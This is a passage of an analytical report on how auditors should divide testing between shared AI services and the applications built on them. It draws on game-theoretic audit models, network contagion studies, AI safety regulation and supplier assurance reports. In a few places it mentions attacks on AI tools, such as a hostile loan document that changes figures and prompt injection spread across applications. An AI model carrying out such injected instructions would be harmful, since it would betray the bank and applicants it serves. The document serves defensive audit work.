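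Jung and colleagues' system caused harm in 19.2% of 1,000 scenarios across four models, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier methods. It also used 41.5% of the tools on average, compared with 13.9% and 23.7%. But its scenarios involved almost three times as many tool calls as those of the earlier method with the 10.5% harm rate, so it caused roughly 40% less harm per call. Replacing tools around a known weakness can also produce many harmful scenarios from one flaw. An auditor should count distinct flaws found per day of work, which the harm rate does not measure.

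### When many failures at once are worse

The formula minimises the average loss, so 30 failures spread over many years count the same as 30 in one day. An auditor who fears simultaneous failures should spend more on the service than the formula gives, because only a service flaw can harm most of the applications at once.

In the worked example at t = 0.5 with the 51/49 division, about 27 applications fail on average if the service has no remaining flaw and about 64 if it has one. This assumes the flaw passes through to each application independently.

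| Days on the service | Expected failures | Chance that more than half the applications fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 20% |
| 51 | 29.8 | 7.2% |
| 70 | 30.0 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 30.9 | 2.7% |

Spending 70 days on the service instead of 51 adds only 0.2 expected failures but makes a mass failure about a third less likely. An auditor who wanted to keep the chance of a mass failure below 5%, or who believed that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, would choose about 70 days. An auditor who cared only about mass failures would spend all 100 days on the service.

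An auditor can also plan for the worst case among estimates of t, rather than among failures. If the auditor knows only that t is between 0.1 and 1, giving the service about 43 days keeps the expected loss within 1.3 of the best possible at any value in that range. Spending all the days on applications could leave the expected loss about 8 above the best possible. The service gets fewer than the 51 days that are best if t = 0.5, because it might be nearly harmless to its customers. All these calculations assume that attackers do not react to the auditor's choices.

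### Cheaper testing by AI

AI systems can raise a, b or both. The next table shows the best way to divide the 100 days when testing becomes five times as fast, with everything else as in the worked example.

| Faster testing | a | b | Days on the service | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.02 | 0.2 | 51 | 29.8 |
| At the service | 0.1 | 0.2 | 27 | 26.4 |
| At the applications | 0.02 | 1 | 18 | 19.3 |
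| In both places | 0.1 | 1 | 19 | 14.6 |

In all three cases the service should get fewer days. Even when only service testing speeds up, the auditor soon leaves little risk there and can spend the time saved on the applications. The result depends on the size of the budget. In the first two rows, a budget of only 20 days would still go entirely to the service.

One recent speed-up applies to shared software libraries rather than AI services. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. They compiled each test together with its library and automatically generated a mathematical statement that the compiled program does not crash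 on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program checked it. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version.

The project covered 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Experts had earlier needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one small operating system. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

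They also cover only the ways the fuzz tests use each library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof correctly shows that this never crashes. But a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, which the library is supposed to allow, runs 16 bytes past the end.

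For 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the available functions the fuzz tests use. The average was 22.1% and the median was 9.4%. They used AI agents to write broader tests that try many permitted sequences of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions on average. Proving that the broader tests never crash is harder because the library's internal state can change with every call, so they published the tests as a challenge to others.

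A proof changes the allocation formula differently from a faster test because it removes one kind of flaw completely and leaves the others. If flaws were spread evenly over a service's functions, and proofs eliminated every flaw in 22.1% of them, the starting probability p would fall from 0.2 to 0.156. The service's best share of the testing budget would fall from 51 days to 40. This estimate is optimistic for an AI service, since a crash-free library does not prevent prompt injection or credential theft.

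Many of the applications' own flaws are harder to detect automatically. If the hospital's assistant shows a doctor the wrong patient's record, nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such *logic bugs*, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It also reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to find them worked best. The security company Snyk gave Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, a generic instruction to look for flaws in four open-source projects. The model found one of four vulnerabilities, in a small login library of about 7,000 lines, at an average cost of $0.92 to $1.52 per project. At that price an auditor can afford to scan every application, but four projects are far too few to estimate b.

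Human review and patching can also become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic's model produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12.4%. The true share may be higher, because some projects may have fixed flaws without telling the company. Others had only just received their reports.

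The rates a and b should therefore measure how fast testing leads to repairs, not how fast it finds flaws. If the provider in the worked example repaired only 12.4% of the flaws the auditor found, while application developers repaired all of theirs, the service would need about 312 dependents instead of 39 to justify testing it on the first day. A company that hosts its own model can probably repair flaws faster than volunteers can, but an auditor should ask for the company's repair record before assigning half the budget to its service.

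## How attackers and companies respond to audit priorities

The rule for dividing the 100 days did not account for how attackers and companies react to the auditor's choices. An attacker who learns that auditors always test the largest services first can turn to an untested application, and a company may test more or less because of what others do. Economists study such reactions with *game theory*, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Most of the relevant models concern abstract networks, airlines, hospitals or terrorism, and the one that covers AI developers contains no data.

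### An attacker who knows the schedule

Suppose an auditor has time this month to audit either a service or an application, and an attacker will attack one of them. An attack on the audited target fails. A successful attack causes a loss of 12 at the service or 4 at the application.

| | Attack on the service | Attack on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor tests the service | 0 | 4 |
| Auditor tests the application | 12 | 0 |

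If the auditor always tests the service, an attacker who knows this attacks the application, and the loss is 4. The auditor can do better by testing the service with probability p and the application otherwise. The expected loss is then 12(1 − p) from an attack on the service and 4p from an attack on the application. At p = 0.75, the expected loss is 3 whichever target the attacker picks.

This works only if the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. An attacker who can see which target the auditor tested, perhaps from a published certificate, will attack the other one. The expected loss is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6, which is worse than always testing the service.

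An auditor who can split the month between the service and the application doesn't need secrecy. If three quarters of the month stops three quarters of the attacks on the service, and the remaining quarter stops a quarter of those on the application, the expected loss is again 3 for either target. Random choice is therefore most useful when visits are hard to divide, for example because each needs a long set-up.

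Testing only the service remains best if the service is still the more attractive target after the audit. If a full audit stops only 60% of attacks on the service, an attack there still causes an expected loss of 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, compared with 4 at the untested application. Moving any effort to the application would then increase the expected loss. In general, the service should get all the effort if V(1 − d) is at least v, where V and v are the losses from a successful attack on the service and the application, and d is the share of attacks on the service that a full audit stops.

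Large services often meet this condition. With 100 equal applications and a pass-through rate of 0.5, a successful attack on the service harms 50 applications, compared with one for a direct attack on an application. The audit would have to stop more than 98% of attacks on the service before an attacker preferred a single application. This assumes that the two targets are equally easy to attack and that the attacker can attack only once. A weakly defended application with valuable records could become the better target even if the audit stopped far fewer attacks on the service.

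### Random audits and penalties

*Audit Games* (Blocki and colleagues, 2013) models a defender, such as a hospital, that checks for violations by an adversary, such as an employee. The hospital commits to a random inspection plan and a level of punishment. The employee learns both and then decides what to do. The plan can be public because it doesn't reveal which inspection will happen next.

Penalties can deter attacks as well as shift them to another target. In the example above, suppose the attacker gains whatever the auditor loses, pays a penalty x if caught, and can choose not to attack. If the auditor tests the service with probability p, attacking the service isn't worthwhile when 12(1 − p) is at most xp, and attacking the application isn't worthwhile when 4p is at most x(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if x is at least √(12 × 4), or about 6.9. With a penalty of 7, testing the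 service about 63.4% of the time deters both attacks.

Penalties work better against insiders and audited companies than against outside hackers, because a hospital can dismiss an employee, but a provider may never identify a hacker in another country. In Blocki and colleagues' model, setting harsh punishments also lowers the defender's utility.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) gives the defender several inspectors, but fewer than there are targets, and some can't inspect certain targets. For example, the bank's own testers can't enter the model provider's data centre, so a randomized audit plan can't send them there. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many different agents at once, who may misreport, and chooses the audit plan by its result in the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. This is closer to the position of a regulator overseeing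 hundreds of companies than to that of a defender facing one hacker.

None of these games needs a network. An auditor can still apply them to a shared service by including the harm to all its dependents in the loss from an attack on it, such as the 12 above.

### An attacker whose aims are unknown

The auditor may not know what an attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources among targets without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees the defences and picks the target whose value multiplied by the chance of success is highest. Each additional unit of protection reduces the chance of success by less than the last, and the chance never reaches zero. Under these assumptions, the defender has one best plan and no reason to randomise, as Bier (2005) explains in an earlier account of the model.

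In this model, a target can be too secure. Suppose attackers choose between the bank's loan tool and the shop's chatbot in proportion to their chances of success. An attack on the loan tool succeeds half the time and causes a loss of 10, and nobody can improve the tool's defences. An attack on the chatbot causes a loss of 4.

| Chance of success at the chatbot | Share of attacks on the bank | Expected loss |
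|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56% | 3.49 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 4.23 |

Making the chatbot safer raises the total loss, even if the extra protection is free, because more attackers then target the bank. Attackers with a better alternative might give up instead. Bier covers this case in an extension where protection can reduce the number of attacks as well as redirect them.

The model also supports leaving many small targets untested. Suppose an attacker will hit one of 100 identical applications, and a successful attack causes a $100,000 loss. If a $1,000 day of testing lowers the chance of success at one application from 0.5 to 0.3, it saves at most 0.01 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $200. Bier shows that as the number of identical targets grows, the best plan eventually protects none of them. If one target is more likely to be attacked than any other, the defender should act almost as if it were the only one. This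 is a good argument for testing hubs first, but it depends on the attacker making a single attack, and an attacker may be able to send the same prompt injection to all 100 applications.

Bier and colleagues find that the defender prefers to make its plan public, because visible defences steer attackers towards targets where they do less damage. When each owner decides separately, secrecy can be better, because a visible burglar alarm diverts burglars to neighbouring houses, whereas a hidden device makes every house riskier to rob. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites research finding that car owners who paid for LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars, received less than a tenth of its total benefit. A visible security certificate could similarly divert attacks to uncertified competitors, although the models do not estimate how often this happens.

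### Attacks that move from the edge to the hub

*Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a designer who chooses both a network and its defences. An attacker sees these choices, captures undefended nodes and uses them to reach the defended ones. If a units of attack meet d units of defence, the attack succeeds with probability a^γ/(a^γ + d^γ), where γ > 0 sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. The winner keeps its resources and can fight again.

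In a wide range of large connected networks, a star with all the defences at its centre is provably the best design or only negligibly worse than the best. *Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) illustrates the reasoning with 12 nodes and four units each of attack and defence. In a star, the attacker captures four outer nodes and then attacks the centre with all four units. The centre survives half the time, which leaves eight connected nodes. If the designer builds two linked hubs with two units of defence each, the attacker can fight them separately. All eight remaining nodes then survive with probability 1/4, four survive with probability 1/4, and none survive with probability 1/2. If a network's value is the square of the number of connected nodes, the star is worth 0.5 × 64 = 32 on average and the two hubs are worth 0.25 × 64 + 0.25 × 16 = 20.

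An attacker's move to undefended nodes doesn't by itself make hub-first defence a mistake. In this example, the designer gives up four outer nodes to concentrate on defending the centre.

A service with many applications has the same star shape but differs from the model in other ways. In the model, compromise can spread in both directions along a link, while most applications can't compromise their provider. The auditor also can't redesign the network. The model's network is valuable because it keeps nodes connected to one another, as in a telephone system, whereas the bank gains little from the shop using the same AI service.

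Other work drops the freedom to redesign the network. *How do you defend a network?* (2017) proves that the best defence protects either every node or a smallest set that blocks the attacker's ways of splitting the network. In a star, that set is the hub. Dziubiński and colleagues work through a star with one hub and three outer nodes, in which captured nodes don't infect others. Value is again the square of the number of connected nodes. If protecting a node costs 3.5, the best defence depends on what it costs to attack one:

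| Cost of attacking a node | Nodes to protect | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All four | No attack |
| 1 to 5 | None | Removes the hub |
| 5 to 7 | The hub | Removes one outer node |
| 7 to 13 | The hub | No attack |
| Above 13 | None | No attack |

Protecting only the hub is best when attack costs are in the middle of the range. When attacks are cheaper, the attacker would remove so many outer nodes that protecting the hub alone isn't worth the cost. AI tools that make attacks cheaper could therefore weaken the case for protecting only hubs, although the thresholds in the table apply only to this small star.

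### When each company chooses its own protection

In practice, the provider, the hospital and the bank each decide how much to test, whereas the analysis so far has assumed a single defender. Kunreuther and Heal show how one company's neglect can discourage another from investing in security. Their main example is two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. An airline that screens the bags it checks in protects itself from a bomb in one of those bags, but not from a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline.

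Let c be the cost of protection, p the probability that an unprotected company suffers a loss L from its own weakness, and q the probability that an unprotected partner infects it. A company can suffer the loss only once. If the partner is unprotected, the company's expected cost is c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. Protection is worthwhile only if

c < pL(1 − q)

If the partner is protected, the condition is the easier one, c < pL. With p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = $1,000 and c = $95, one company's expected costs are:

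| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys protection | $95 | $295 |
| Company does not | $100 | $280 |

Each company wants to do what the other does. Either both buy protection and pay $95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose $280. If protection cost less than $80, both would always buy it, and if it cost more than $100, neither would. A tax of slightly more than $15 on unprotected companies would make protection worthwhile even for a company whose partner had none. Persuading one company to buy protection would also lead the other to buy it.

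The problem gets worse in computer networks where one infected machine can infect all the others. With n companies, the condition becomes c < pL(1 − q)^(n − 1) when none of the other companies is protected. With ten companies and the same numbers, protection would have to cost less than about $13 to be worthwhile.

Possible flaws in a shared AI service mostly discourage testing by its customers, rather than by its provider. A flaw in the model can harm a bank that uses the service even if the bank's own software is perfect, so the bank gains less from testing that software. The bank's mistakes rarely harm the provider. The provider's main incentive problem is that it doesn't bear all of its customers' losses.

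Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, change one important assumption. In their model, protection also blocks infections that arrive from others, so a company has more reason to protect itself when its neighbours are careless. Each company buys a probability of being immune, an attack starts at a random node, and it spreads over two-way links among the nodes that aren't immune. They give an example with one hub and four outer nodes:

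| | Hub's immunity | Each outer node's immunity | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies choose separately | 20% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Best plan for the group | 100% | 20% | 0.64 |

Separate choices produce fewer infections, but at too high a price, since four companies pay for full protection when one could have done so.

The example is flawed because, under Acemoglu and colleagues' cost formula, an outer node would do slightly better with about 45% immunity than with 100%, so the companies would not all stick to the choices in the first row. A steadily steepening cost curve fixes this. If the marginal cost rises linearly from 0 to 0.2 at 20% immunity, then linearly to 0.36 at 100%, infections and protection together cost 1.16 when companies choose separately and 0.96 under the best plan.

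With two-way links, the best plan is also stable in the repaired example, because poorly protected outer nodes would put an unprotected hub at great risk. If infections can travel only from the hub outwards, as in most of an AI dependency graph, the hub's operator never has an incentive to choose more than 20% immunity, and the wasteful outcome is the only stable one. This is a reason for an outside auditor to test the shared service even when its customers are already careful.

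The result depends on costs, though. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when attacks are random and the cost of protection rises steeply enough, everyone on a tree-shaped network, such as a star, protects too little. When attackers choose their targets, companies also have a motive to protect too much, because each can push the attack towards someone else.

### Safety requirements on producers and specialists

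Regulators can try to correct these incentives with minimum standards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a producer of general-purpose AI, a specialist that adapts it for one use, and a regulator that can set a safety floor for either or both. The producer raises safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. They share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, their payoffs are

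Producer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the producer's share of revenue. The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain over δ, but the effect is easier to follow if each gets half.

| Minimum standard | Producer's level | Final level | Producer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
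| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the producer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the producer invests in safety because the specialist adds only 0.25 to whatever level it receives. With a safety floor of 0.49, the producer can do nothing, because it knows the specialist will pay to reach the floor rather than leave the market. The producer saves money, the specialist earns almost nothing, and the product is less safe than it would be without the floor. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and floors near the bottom of that range cut safety by almost a quarter.

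Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, there is some weak safety floor on the specialist that makes the product less safe. In a separate example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

Regulating both levels prevents the producer from passing its work to the specialist. In the last row of the table, both companies earn more than without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. A strong floor on the specialist alone reaches the same safety level in this example, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and produces less total profit.

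In the model, safety is a single quantity, and a specialist can make up for anything the producer leaves out. In practice, the specialist often can't make up for the producer's security flaws. The bank, for example, can add a filter for hostile prompts, but it can't repair an error in the provider's servers. If regulators examined only the bank and the provider neglected its hosting as a result, the bank might be unable to meet the standard however much it spent.

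### Testing instead of a minimum standard

Laufer and colleagues' model treats a floor as always enforced and leaves out testing, which can miss a product that falls short. In their example, if the producer does nothing, meeting a floor of 0.49 lowers the specialist's payoff by 0.058 compared with stopping at its preferred level of 0.25. The specialist will then comply only if the expected penalty (the chance of being caught times the penalty) is at least that large. If a test catches half of all failures, the penalty would have to be at least 0.115.

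If the expected penalty is smaller, the producer has to provide some safety, but it can still provide less than before. The specialist's cost of reaching 0.49 falls as the producer provides more. With an expected penalty of 0.01, the specialist complies as long as the producer reaches 0.14. The producer then earns 0.225 instead of 0.188, and the final safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A weak test of applications alone can therefore lower safety too, although it shifts less of the work to the specialist than a floor that is certain to be enforced.

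Testing the producer as well would prevent this, even with a lenient requirement. If the producer must stay at 0.25, the level it chose before regulation, a floor of 0.49 on the specialist leaves the final level at 0.50. An auditor who mainly tests applications could therefore still help by checking that the provider hasn't cut its own testing.

Tests can also raise safety directly when they lead to repairs. Suppose an auditor finds and fixes enough flaws to add 0.1 to the safety of the finished product, whatever the companies do. Because revenue rises linearly with safety, each company still gains the same amount from a further improvement, so both invest as before and safety reaches 0.60. If customers valued each further improvement less than the last, the companies would invest less and offset part of the auditor's improvement.

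### Whether customers test less after a supplier's audit

A supplier's audit affects its customers differently depending on what those customers would otherwise have tested. In the earlier budget example, an application has its own flaw with probability 0.3, the service has one with probability 0.2, and the pass-through rate is 0.5. Suppose a breach costs $100,000 and an audit cuts the probability of a flaw in the service to 0.04.

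| Customer's action | Value before the audit | Value after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the application's own flaw | $27,000 | $29,400 |
| Add a filter that halves the pass-through rate | $3,500 | $700 |

The customer now gains a little more from fixing its own software, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model, because a flaw in the service is less likely to cause a breach despite those fixes. It gains much less from the filter, as Acemoglu and colleagues' model would suggest. The customer could then reasonably save effort by testing filters less, but it would be a mistake to test its own permissions and code less.

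Customers may make that mistake if they read a supplier's certificate as a guarantee for the whole product. None of these models measures how often they do. British financial firms rely heavily on suppliers' assurances, but this doesn't show how often customers make the mistake, because the firms might not have tested more without those assurances. Finding out would require comparing how much and what customers tested before and after their supplier passed an audit, and making the same comparison for similar customers of a supplier that had no audit.

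## Who audits shared services, and how applications reuse the results

A bank that wants to rely on an audit of its model provider needs to know who did the audit, what the auditors could examine and whether the service has changed since. The bank can rarely repeat the work itself. A provider will not let thousands of customers inspect its servers or study how it trained its model, and its terms of service may forbid them from attacking its safeguards. The provider can see the text that the bank sends, but not which files the bank's tool can open or what happens to the answers.

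The problem affects important systems. Third-party AI was present in 53% of the "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to write audit and inspection rights into their contracts with technology suppliers, as Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains. If a service supports a critical function, the supplier must also take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. The hospital and the shop would have to negotiate such rights without this legal backing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give developers technical documentation, but this documentation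 does not replace being able to test the model.

### Access for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent specialists inspect the leading AI companies on everyone's behalf. Depending on the level of assurance, auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. To protect its secrets, a company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

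The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, where auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A customer who receives an audit result should ask which level the audit reached.

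Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry, so that they remain independent. Standard terms would stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *Safe harbours* would protect people who test in good faith from legal action if they follow established practice.

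There is more expert support for such audits than evidence of their effects. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would reduce it. But the survey assumed that audits would be compulsory, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, and only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

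The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, later in 2026, fell short of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. The researchers at OpenAI had a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's right to redact the findings fits the proposal better, since it accepts redacted public versions if the company's board and, in some cases, regulators get the full text. The researchers were also investigating only one incident, so their findings could not give OpenAI's customers general assurance.

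Even an ideal audit of this kind would not measure the pass-through rate, because it examines the AI company and not the bank's loan tool.

### How regulators single out important providers

Regulators can compel a provider to give them information that it would refuse to give a customer. Three European regimes single out certain providers or models for special attention, and each uses a different test to select them.

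| | DORA | UK critical third parties | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Technology suppliers to financial firms | Suppliers to financial firms | General-purpose AI models |
| Numerical test | 10% shares of firms and assets, plus other conditions | None | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Main powers | Information, inspections, recommendations | Information, assessments, binding rules | Information, model evaluations, orders to reduce risk |
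| Early December 2026 | 19 suppliers, no specialist AI developer | Nine suppliers, no specialist AI developer | Commission has begun demanding information |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the official text of DORA, sets four criteria for calling a supplier critical: the harm a large failure would cause, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, their reliance on it for critical functions, and the difficulty of replacing it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into a two-step test. First, supervisors calculate what share of each category of financial firm uses the supplier for critical or important functions, and what share of the category's assets those firms hold. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* gives the thresholds as 10%. A supplier that meets all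 the first-step conditions then goes through a more qualitative review, and it has six weeks to object to a designation.

Suppose a national market had 400 banks, of which 120 used a model to draft emails and another 30 used it to assess loans. Only the 30 would normally count, so the model's share would be 7.5% and the supplier would miss the threshold, although its degree is 150. The supervisors take their data from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A model that banks reach through another company's product may be harder to spot in those registers.

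Once the authorities have designated a supplier, they can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. Shaping Tomorrow's *Inside the Perimeter* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of a breach. DORA applies these penalties for at most six months, and only when a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, so a supplier can reject a recommendation without penalty. A company with a turnover of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would face a maximum of $1 million a day and about $180 million in total. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service. Clancy and Pielichata report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that risk managers have questioned how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies, even though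 the list of designated suppliers includes some of their European subsidiaries.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Some AI companies have expressed interest in joining the regime, but the officials gave no timetable. Until these developers are designated, supervisors may be able to examine them indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors could look more closely at suppliers' suppliers by assessing how designated companies manage subcontracting.

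Britain leaves more to the Treasury's judgment. Under section 312L, *Critical third parties*, of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services and the number and types of firms that use them, but the law sets no numerical threshold.

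The first four designations covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle companies and took effect on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that specific AI firms may need to be designated too, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). From 2027, financial firms must report more detail about their suppliers, which will give regulators better data for these decisions, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes.

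Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are under oversight, also develop AI models. But the British regime covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The announcement names companies but not services, so it is unclear whether regulators will examine Gemini when a bank rents it through Google Cloud.

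The AI Act classifies models rather than companies. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the systemic-risk class after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, capabilities and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Having that many users does not automatically put a model in the class, because reach is only one of the criteria.

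Counting registered users also leaves out indirect ones. If the chatbot vendor in the earlier example registers but its 400 shops do not, the vendor and shops together count as one user.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of $36.5 billion, that would be about $1.1 billion, six times the DORA maximum. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time in August 2026. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety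 and copyright. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the developers.

Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that the AI Act addresses whether a system is fit to rely on, while DORA and the British regime address whether a service keeps running or recovers after a failure. A provider could do well on both counts and still supply a model that follows an instruction hidden in a loan document. In both the EU and Britain, the bank also remains responsible for its own supplier risks even when the provider is supervised.

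### Testing once for many customers

In a *pooled audit*, several customers share one audit team. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European financial firms, has audited large cloud providers this way. The EU's rules on technology contracts for critical functions allow a bank to use pooled audits, as well as certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. But the bank must not rely on those certificates and reports alone over time, and it must keep the right to do its own audit.

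The bank's auditor should check that the pool examined the version of the service the bank uses. If the pool tested the standard hosted model but the bank uses one it has fine-tuned, the findings about the provider's servers may apply, but those about the model's behaviour may not. The auditor also needs evidence that the provider fixed the problems the pool found.

DORA has a similar arrangement for penetration tests. If a test for one bank could disrupt the provider's other customers or expose their data, the provider can hire an outside tester directly, and one bank directs the test for a group. The test then counts under DORA as a threat-led test by every bank in the group. It covers the shared service, so each bank still has to find out how far an intruder could get from that service into its own systems. If the testers obtained a key that the provider holds for its customers, the bank's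 auditor should check what that key gives access to at the bank. In the Drift theft, this access depended on which connections each customer had granted.

A security control is a safeguard, such as a locked server room or a rule about who gets an account. US government agencies use what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *common controls* in its security standards. Assessors examine a common control once, and many systems then *inherit* the result. A *hybrid* control is partly inherited. For example, a cloud company may provide a secure login system while each agency decides who may log in. A *system-specific* control, such as the standing instructions in an agency's chatbot, belongs to one application.

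An application's auditor has to test the local part of every hybrid control and all system-specific controls. The auditor should also confirm that the application runs entirely inside the protected system. If an agency's assistant runs on an approved cloud but sends text to a model hosted elsewhere, the cloud's locks and guards do not protect that text after it leaves.

Private companies more often rely on supplier assurance reports. A common kind is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant evaluates a supplier's security controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

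Such a report can treat subcontractors in two ways. Under the *inclusive* method, the accountant also tests the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the *carve-out* method, the report describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the supplier expects it to have, but the accountant does not test them. The customer's auditor then needs the subcontractor's own report. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, and the accountant assumes that they do when giving the supplier a good result.

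### From a supplier's report to the remaining tests

Suppose the bank's auditor receives a Type 2 report on the model service behind the loan tool. The report covers January to September and leaves out the cloud host. The invented figures below compare the days the auditor would need to test everything from scratch, if the provider allowed it, with the days needed after reading the report.

| Question | What the supplier's report provides | Remaining work | Days from scratch | Days with report |
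|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can other customers reach the bank's traffic? | Test passed | Confirm that it covers the bank's type of account | 5 | 0.5 |
| Who can release a new model version? | One failure: a former employee kept access for nine days | Ask what happened in those nine days, and for proof of repair | 3 | 0.5 |
| Is the cloud host secure? | Host left out | Read the host's own report | 3 | 1 |
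| Are the access keys safe? | Provider's half passed | Test how the bank stores and replaces its keys | 2 | 1 |
| Can a hostile loan document change the figures? | Nothing | Attack the finished tool | 4 | 4 |
| Can the tool open other applicants' files? | Nothing | Test its permissions | 2 | 2 |
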